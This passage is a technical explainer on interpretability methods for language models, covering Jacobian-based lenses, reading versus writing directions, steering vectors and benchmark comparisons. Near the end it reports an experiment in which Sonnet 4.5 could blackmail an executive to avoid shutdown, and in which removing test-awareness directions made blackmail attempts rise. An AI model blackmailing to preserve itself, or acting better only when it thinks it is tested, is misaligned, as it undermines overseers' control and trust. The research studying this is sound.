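For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden's matrices reproduced the final vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision. The models included Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used double precision on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the error fell below $10^{-13}$. The ordinary Jacobian did not closely reproduce the output.

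These are rounding errors. The formulas guarantee that the matrices reproduce the output, so the test confirms that the code is correct but reveals nothing new about language models.

### Different matrices, same output

Many different matrices can reproduce the output for a single input. For example, let $y = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(2, 3)$, where $y = 6$.

| Method | Coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Coefficients times input |
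|---|---|---|
| Hold $x_1$ constant | 0, 2 | 6 |
| Hold $x_2$ constant | 3, 0 | 6 |
| Half of each derivative | 1.5, 1 | 6 |
| Ordinary derivative | 3, 2 | 12 |

The first three are exact, but they assign different importance to the inputs. A gated MLP multiplies two quantities in the same way. Golden holds one of them constant, while the R-lens halves the derivative with respect to each.

For any function and any nonzero input, the matrix $y\,x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ maps $x$ to $y$ exactly. It depends only on the input and the output, so it contains no information about the layers between them. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it is built from the network's own weights, but the fact that it reproduces the output is not evidence that its directions are meaningful.

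### Singular vectors and steering

To interpret the matrices, Golden split each one into its singular directions:

$$J_i^{+} x_i = \sum_k s_k\,(v_k^\top x_i)\,u_k$$

Each input direction $v_k$ has an output direction $u_k$ and a singular value $s_k$. Golden used the unembedding matrix to translate the output directions into tokens, and translated the input directions by finding the closest token embeddings.

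For the Marin prompt, the strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B gave possible next words, including "first" and the model's actual prediction, "most". The input directions gave "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens with no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicted "only", the directions for early layers were unintelligible. Words about bridges and roads appeared clearly by layer 25, and the last layer added "span", "deck" and "coastline".

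The terms in the formula have to add up to the final vector, so it is unsurprising that a strong output direction resembles the predicted word. "Coastline" is more interesting because the model didn't predict it, but Golden didn't remove that direction to see whether the model used it.

A few directions dominate most of the matrices. Golden measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with only one direction has a stable rank of 1. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. Golden concludes that language models work in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. But the stable rank doesn't include the factor $v_k^\top x_i$, so a direction with a large singular value may contribute little to the output if the embedding is nearly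 orthogonal to $v_k$.

Golden also used the matrices for steering. The phrase "The Golden Gate" makes the models predict "Bridge". Golden computed the detached Jacobian from this phrase's embeddings to an intermediate layer, multiplied it by the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the new prompt's activation at that layer. With this steering, Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B, given a prompt about visiting Arizona, wrote about hiking the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Gemma 3 12B wrote about a nonexistent Broadway show named after the bridge.

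Golden considers this evidence that the matrices capture real semantic content. But the paper gives only three examples and doesn't compare the method with simpler ways of steering. The matrices are also no longer guaranteed to be exact when applied to a new prompt. The method may work much like adding a fixed vector, since a matrix with one dominant direction produces nearly the same output direction for every input. Llama's prompts also all begin with the same special token, so that token's matrix contributes the same vector each time.

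### Reconstructing an output and predicting a response

At $x = 1$, the function $x\,\sigma(x)$ outputs 0.731. Holding $\sigma(x)$ constant gives a slope of 0.731, which reproduces the output exactly when multiplied by $x$. The true derivative is about 0.928, because raising $x$ also raises $\sigma(x)$. If $x$ increases to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094. The true derivative predicts a rise of 0.093, but the slope of 0.731 predicts only 0.073.

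In general, no choice of slopes can both reproduce the output and predict how it responds to small changes in the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that an affine function of $D$ inputs is defined by $D$ slopes and a constant, so $D$ numbers can't describe it fully. For example, take $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The output is 1, so a slope that reproduces it has to be 0.5, but small changes to $x$ have no effect, so the slope that predicts responses is 0. Srinivas and Fleuret report the ordinary derivative together with the contributions of the constants to solve this problem.

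In a transformer, the frozen terms include the attention weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also holds attention weights and normalisation constant to trace how a model produced an answer. The simplified model matches the original's outputs exactly on the prompt being studied, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may respond differently to changes. It also can't explain why attention moved information from one position to another. For example, the original model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the method attributed little influence to the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word acts mainly through the attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a method for explaining those weights.

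Normalisation can also make a large difference to the effect of an edit. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tested setting four selected coordinates to zero before a model's full-attention layers. In a model with 340 million parameters, this cut the average score on four tasks from 28.9% to 4.5%. With the original divisor kept in the normalisation step at each edited site, the score fell only to 15.2%. In a larger model, keeping the divisor made the damage worse on both reported tasks.

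Freezing can help, though. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for attention heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when other heads are removed. Holding the normalisation divisors at their original values raised the score for identifying these heads from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect.

Frozen slopes can predict the effects of large changes better than true derivatives. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a model's activations with those from a similar prompt in which two names had swapped roles, and measured how the model's preference between the names changed. They then estimated these effects without rerunning the model for each replacement, by multiplying the change in activation by a slope. One set of slopes came from ordinary derivatives, and the other, called RelP, came from the same kinds of rule as the R-lens but let the attention weights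 vary. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the measured effects.

| Model | Residual stream: derivative | Residual stream: RelP | MLP outputs: derivative | MLP outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

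For attention outputs, the gains were usually small, and in GPT-2 Small the ordinary derivative did slightly better.

The function $x\,\sigma(x)$ shows how this can happen. Moving from $x = 1$ to $x = -1$ lowers the output by 1. The frozen slope predicts a fall of 1.46 and the true derivative predicts 1.86. Both are too large, but the frozen slope's prediction is closer. RelP's advantage is not guaranteed, and its lower scores on Qwen2-7B suggest it may be less reliable on larger models. All the prompts in this comparison also followed a few similar templates.

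### One input or the whole data set

For an eight-token prompt, Golden's method takes about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds on Qwen 3 14B. On Llama, it produces eight matrices with about 75 million entries in total, and 1,000 such prompts would take just under three hours. A faster method, Lanczos iteration, finds the strongest singular directions without computing the whole matrix. Golden used it to find the top 16 directions in Gemma 3 4B for prompts of up to 100 tokens.

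The matrices also can't be reused for other prompts. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian becomes extremely different a short distance from the input, but thinks this matters less for language models because real prompts only use a fixed set of token embeddings. That is a fair defence when the aim is to describe how the model processed a prompt, but it doesn't apply to steering or ablation, because they produce activations that no prompt would.

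Golden suggests computing the matrices for many prompts and looking for patterns. The simplest way to combine them would be to average them. This would resemble the R-lens, except that the R-lens lets the attention weights vary.

A regression map is rarely exact for any one input, but it is the best affine fit over all of them. For $x\,\sigma(x)$ with Gaussian inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the regression line is $0.207 + 0.5x$. It gives 0.707 at $x = 1$, where the true value is 0.731, and −0.293 at $x = -1$, where the true value is −0.269. The frozen slope from $x = 1$ is exact there but gives −0.731 at $x = -1$. Its mean squared error over all inputs is about 0.16, compared with 0.06 for the regression line.

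## Directions for changing what a model does

A regression can find a direction that predicts a concept well but works poorly for changing it. Stefan Haufe and colleagues described this problem and a simple correction in 2014, in work on decoding brain recordings, before anyone had steered a language model.

### Reading and writing directions

Take the earlier two-number activation again, and let $z$ be the strength of the concept of interest and $n$ the strength of the other one:

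$$h = z\,(1, 0) + n\,(1, 1) = (z + n,\ n)$$

Let $z$ and $n$ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A regression that predicts $z$ from $h$ has the weights

$$w = \mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the reading direction found earlier. On its own, the second number is no help in predicting $z$. It gets a weight of −1 only because it cancels the $n$ in the first number. The network writes the concept along $(1, 0)$, and multiplying the weights by the covariance gives this direction back:

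$$\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = (1, 0)$$

This is Haufe's correction. If $z$ has a different variance, one also divides by it. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* describes it as turning a backward model, which predicts the cause from the data, into a forward model, which predicts the data from the cause. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses it because a decoder's raw weights are often nonzero for brain areas that carry no relevant signal but help cancel noise.

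The correction gives the wrong direction when $z$ and $n$ are correlated. If their correlation is 0.5, the regression weights are still $(1, -1)$, but multiplying them by the covariance gives $(1.5, 0.5)$, which is the correct writing direction for $z$ plus half of $n$'s direction.

Derivatives have the same problem. If the later layers use the concept by computing $h_1 - h_2$, their Jacobian is $(1, -1)$ at every activation, so the average Jacobian is also a reading direction. The writing direction depends on how earlier layers produced the activation, which the Jacobian of the later layers doesn't measure. *An Exploration of the J-lens* likewise treats the input singular vectors of the lens matrix as the directions a layer reads from.

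We can still steer with a reading direction. Since $(1, -1) = 2\,(1, 0) - (1, 1)$, adding $(1, -1)$ raises $z$ by 2, with the side effect of lowering $n$ by 1. No other change of the same length raises $z$ more, because the shortest change that raises a reading $w^\top h$ by a given amount is along $w$. If we instead measure the size of a change relative to how activations normally vary, the smallest change that raises the reading by that amount is along $\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w$.

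Side effects can be serious when a method uses the same vectors for reading and writing, as swaps of J-lens vectors do. If the later layers output both $z$ and $n$, the rows of their Jacobian are $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$. An activation with $z = 1$ and $n = 0$ is $(1, 0)$, which is the sum of the two rows. Both coefficients are 1, so swapping them changes nothing. Swapping with the writing directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ correctly gives $(1, 1)$, where $z = 0$ and $n = 1$.

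J-lens swaps often work in real models, so overlap between concepts must usually do less harm there than in this example. If all the writing directions are at right angles to each other, each concept's reading and writing directions are the same.

### Mean differences and classifiers

Researchers often have a set of prompts with a concept and a set without it. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the two simplest ways to get a steering vector from them: subtracting one set's average activation from the other's, or training a linear classifier and using its weights.

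The two are closely related. Let $y$ be 1 for prompts with the concept and 0 for the others, let $p$ be the share of prompts with $y = 1$, and let $d$ be the difference between the group averages. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, y) = p(1-p)\,d, \qquad w = p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1} d$$

so a least-squares classifier's weights are the mean difference multiplied by the inverse covariance, apart from their length. Multiplying by the covariance, as Haufe did, gives back the mean difference. Other classifiers, such as logistic regression, have somewhat different weights but are also reading directions.

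The mean difference is a writing direction for a concept only if the two groups of prompts are otherwise alike. If the prompts about the Golden Gate Bridge also mention fog more often than the other prompts do, the mean difference will partly represent fog. A classifier can correct for this if enough prompts mention the bridge without fog or fog without the bridge.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) combined a classifier with a derivative in a method for image networks called concept activation vectors. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, one trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped images from those for random images. The classifier's weight vector $v$ is the concept activation vector. For each picture of a zebra, one then computes

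$$S = \nabla g(h)^\top v$$

where $g(h)$ is the network's score for "zebra". This is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along $v$. The final result is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive.

The method uses a direction meant for reading a concept as a direction for changing it, which can give the wrong answer. In the two-number example, suppose the network's score is $n$, so its gradient is $(0, 1)$. The classifier direction $(1, -1)$ gives $S = -1$ for every input, which wrongly suggests that the concept lowers the score. The mean difference $(1, 0)$ correctly gives $S = 0$, because raising $z$ has no effect on the score.

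### Inverted relation maps

In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) compared trained classifiers with directions from Jacobians. They found a direction for a concept such as "located in France" by inverting Hernandez and colleagues' relation maps, which take a subject to an answer.

An inverted Jacobian can be a writing direction. In the two-number example, a network that outputs both $z$ and $n$ has the Jacobian

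$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the inverse are the two writing directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. This works only because the Jacobian includes the output for $n$. With the first row alone, the pseudoinverse points along $(1, -1)$ again.

Chanin and colleagues built each map from five examples and kept 192 singular values in the inverse. They compared their method with two baselines, a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) and the average of the activations for each answer. They tested each method on held-out subjects. To measure accuracy, they checked whether the correct concept's vector had the largest inner product with the subject's activation. To measure causality, they subtracted the original concept's vector and added another's at every layer, and counted a success if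 the new answer became more probable than the original.

| Method | Llama2-7b accuracy | Llama2-7b causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average activation | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The advantage in causality was statistically significant in all five random splits of the data for both models, but the advantage in accuracy was significant in every split only for Llama2-7b. On GPT-J, when test questions rather than relations were weighted equally, the classifier was significantly better in one split and the inverted map in another.

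The average activations may have done badly because activations for French and German cities have a lot in common. Two averages of equal length therefore nearly cancel when one is subtracted from the other, which makes the edit weak. So the result is not good evidence against mean differences, which remove the common part first.

The choice of examples mattered a great deal. With a map built from a single example, accuracy was 0.69 if the example had a different answer from the concept, but only 0.31 if it had the same answer. Chanin and colleagues don't know why. Their formulas suggest an explanation. With one example, the map's offset is $b = F(s) - Ws$. If the same example also supplies the object vector $F(s)$, the concept vector is

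$$W^\dagger\big(F(s) - b\big) = W^\dagger W s$$

where $W^\dagger$ is the truncated inverse. This is just the part of the subject's own activation along the map's strongest input directions, and it contains no comparison between France and any other country. An example with a different answer adds the term $W^\dagger(o - o')$, where $o$ and $o'$ are the two object vectors.

The best layer also depended on the purpose. Directions for earlier subject layers worked better for edits, but accuracy rose until about layer 19 of Llama2-7b. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the early layers have not yet added all the relevant facts to the subject's activation.

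### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, shows that good detection is little guarantee of good steering. It tested a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote training texts, and each method had 144 labelled examples. The detection test included misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense.

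To test steering, Wu and colleagues added the concept's vector to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and reported scores on the other half.

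| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe and the mean difference used the same examples and detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. We would expect this if the probe found a reading direction and the mean difference found something closer to a writing direction. The sparse autoencoder results also fit this explanation, since choosing its features for better detection raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

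ReFT-r1, the best steering method apart from prompting and fine-tuning, trains its vector using derivatives of the model itself. During training, it adds the vector to the activations and adjusts it to make texts that express the concept more probable, while also learning to detect the concept. Using derivatives can't fully explain its high steering score, because the supervised steering vector is also trained to make such texts more probable, and it had the lowest score.

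Wu and colleagues also tested two ways of detecting concepts from the derivatives of a trained classifier. Both scored below 0.5, worse than chance. AxBench did not include a lens or an averaged Jacobian of the model.

### Gradients of a fitted predictor

Some steering methods take derivatives of a predictor fitted to labelled activations, and never differentiate the language model. The main example uses recursive feature machines, which *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied them to language models:

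1. Fit a flexible nonlinear predictor $\hat f$ that says whether an activation comes from a prompt with the concept.
2. Compute the gradient of $\hat f$ at each training activation and average the outer products of the gradients:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \hat f(h_i)\,\nabla \hat f(h_i)^\top$$

3. Fit the predictor again, using $M$ to give more weight to differences between activations along the directions that mattered most. Repeat several times.
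4. Use the leading eigenvector of $M$ as the concept's direction.

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces the matrix $M$ back to Härdle and Stoker's work on average derivatives. Averaging the outer products of gradients, instead of the gradients themselves, prevents slopes of opposite sign from canceling. For $f(h) = h^2$ with Gaussian inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the mean slope is 0 but the mean squared slope is 4. But squaring loses the sign, so the eigenvector doesn't show which way to push. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses the sign by correlating readings along the direction with the labels.

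For detection, the nonlinear predictor helped a little. Beaglehole and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions about hallucinations with Llama-3.1-8B. At the best single layer, it classified 91.6%, 82.0%, 63.9% and 70.2% of cases correctly, compared with 92.0%, 78.6%, 62.6% and 68.6% for linear regression. On the last two sets, scores varied by several points between random splits, more than the difference between the methods.

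To steer a model, they add the concept's direction to the activations at every layer and position. As few as 64 labelled prompts are enough to find the direction. They steered models towards particular human and programming languages, and towards two concepts at once, such as dishonesty and Shakespearean English. They report that earlier methods based on contrasting pairs of prompts failed for some of these concepts.

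These directions are gradients of something that predicts a label, so they are reading directions. In the two-number example, a perfect predictor of $z$ has the gradient $(1, -1)$. The method's success therefore suggests that reading directions can steer well. Anthropic's template lens, whose vectors are mean differences multiplied by an inverse covariance, suggests the same. The probes in AxBench may have performed poorly partly because of how they were trained. A probe with thousands of weights trained on 144 examples can separate the groups along many directions, and some of those directions will have little effect on the model.

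### Splitting a concept vector

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested which part of a mean difference changes what the model does. They recorded Sonnet 4.5's activation just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They then approximated this vector as closely as possible with a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, using no negative coefficients. This J-lens part typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

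They used each part in the test where the model thinks of something, such as a sport, and then names it. The table shows how often a swap moved the new item into the model's top five answers.

| Vectors used for the swap | Success |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in all layers, the 5% fell to zero. So even the small effect of the rest came from later layers writing the concept back along the J-lens directions.

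The comparison makes the J-lens part look somewhat stronger than it is in normal use, because the researchers scaled all changes to the same size. The J-lens part has 6.5% of the variance and therefore about a quarter of the length, so they had to make it about four times as large, while the rest hardly changed in size. J-lens vectors also have an advantage because of how they are computed, as in the ablation test described earlier. Still, the other 93% had surprisingly little effect.

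The difference was smaller when the model had to use a concept without naming it. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues computed mean-difference vectors for the intermediate concept and split them the same way, this time with 25 J-lens vectors. The J-lens part accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, about the same as swapping pure J-lens vectors. Swapping the rest worked in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the J-lens coordinates were held fixed.

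### Does the vector only make the model say the word?

J-lens vectors are computed from how activations affect output tokens, so adding the one for "rugby" might make the model output "rugby" without changing any internal representation of sport. The naming test can't rule this out because it counts outputting the word as success. Bhalla and colleagues' earlier steering tests with lenses have the same limitation.

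Two-step questions are better evidence. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", but after a swap from "spider" to "ant" it answered "6". Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8" for "6", by about 17% of the model's depth. The vector for "ant" might still contain a little of "6", but if that were why the swaps worked, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same layers. The difference supports the view that the model uses "spider" to compute the answer. However, on some questions in the Qwen replication described earlier, swapping the answer was about as effective as swapping the intermediate concept.

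The same vector can also change different answers in different contexts. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers. The swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none for numbers. A tendency to say "China" would not easily explain the results for countries.

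In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues separated saying a concept from using it. They gave the model sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases, as the objection predicts. Removing it in earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country, so the early vector evidently helped the model avoid the word.

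However, changing a model's answers about a concept doesn't always change its other behaviour. In one test, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Getting it to write in French would require a different direction.

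The objection is strongest when the model writes a long answer. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown, and removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

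They conclude that recognising the test had contributed to the model's good behaviour. But the model's reasoning depends on what it has already written, so the removal could have changed the rest of the reasoning just by stopping the model from writing that the scenario was a test. One could check this by blocking the same words in the output without editing the activations.

### Large pushes

A Jacobian predicts the effect of a small change, but steering usually needs a large one. For a smooth function, doubling the change doubles the predicted effect and roughly quadruples the leading error term. The saturated curve $\tanh(10h)$ was an extreme case because its slope at the data was nearly zero, even though a large change in $h$ could make its value jump.

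Normalisation alone can cause a problem. If an activation has length 10 and we add a vector at right angles to it, the next layer receives the sum rescaled to length 1.

| Length of push | Predicted component along the push | Actual component along the push | Component along the original activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

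The Jacobian predicts that the effect grows in proportion to the push, but the effect can never exceed 1. As the push grows, the original activation, which contains the rest of the information the model needs for its answer, becomes a smaller part of the input.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that a stronger push made the model follow its instructions less well, whichever steering method they used. In the earlier layers, too strong a push also made the concept less evident in the text. A stronger change can still help if the original was too weak. When Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of their 192 swaps, successes rose from 76 to 101.

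One solution is to compute the derivatives after adding the push, as ReFT-r1 does during training. This fits its vector to the shifted activations, whereas an average Jacobian is computed only at ordinary activations.

Another approach, from Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, is to steer with the input directions that the Jacobian between two layers stretches most. Finding them takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers and no labelled examples, but one has to try a direction to learn what behaviour it produces. Their post on the method, *Power Steering*, reports that it performs about as well as methods that use more compute to search for pushes with large effects without assuming linearity. A Jacobian can therefore give a useful direction even when the push is too large for it to predict the effect.
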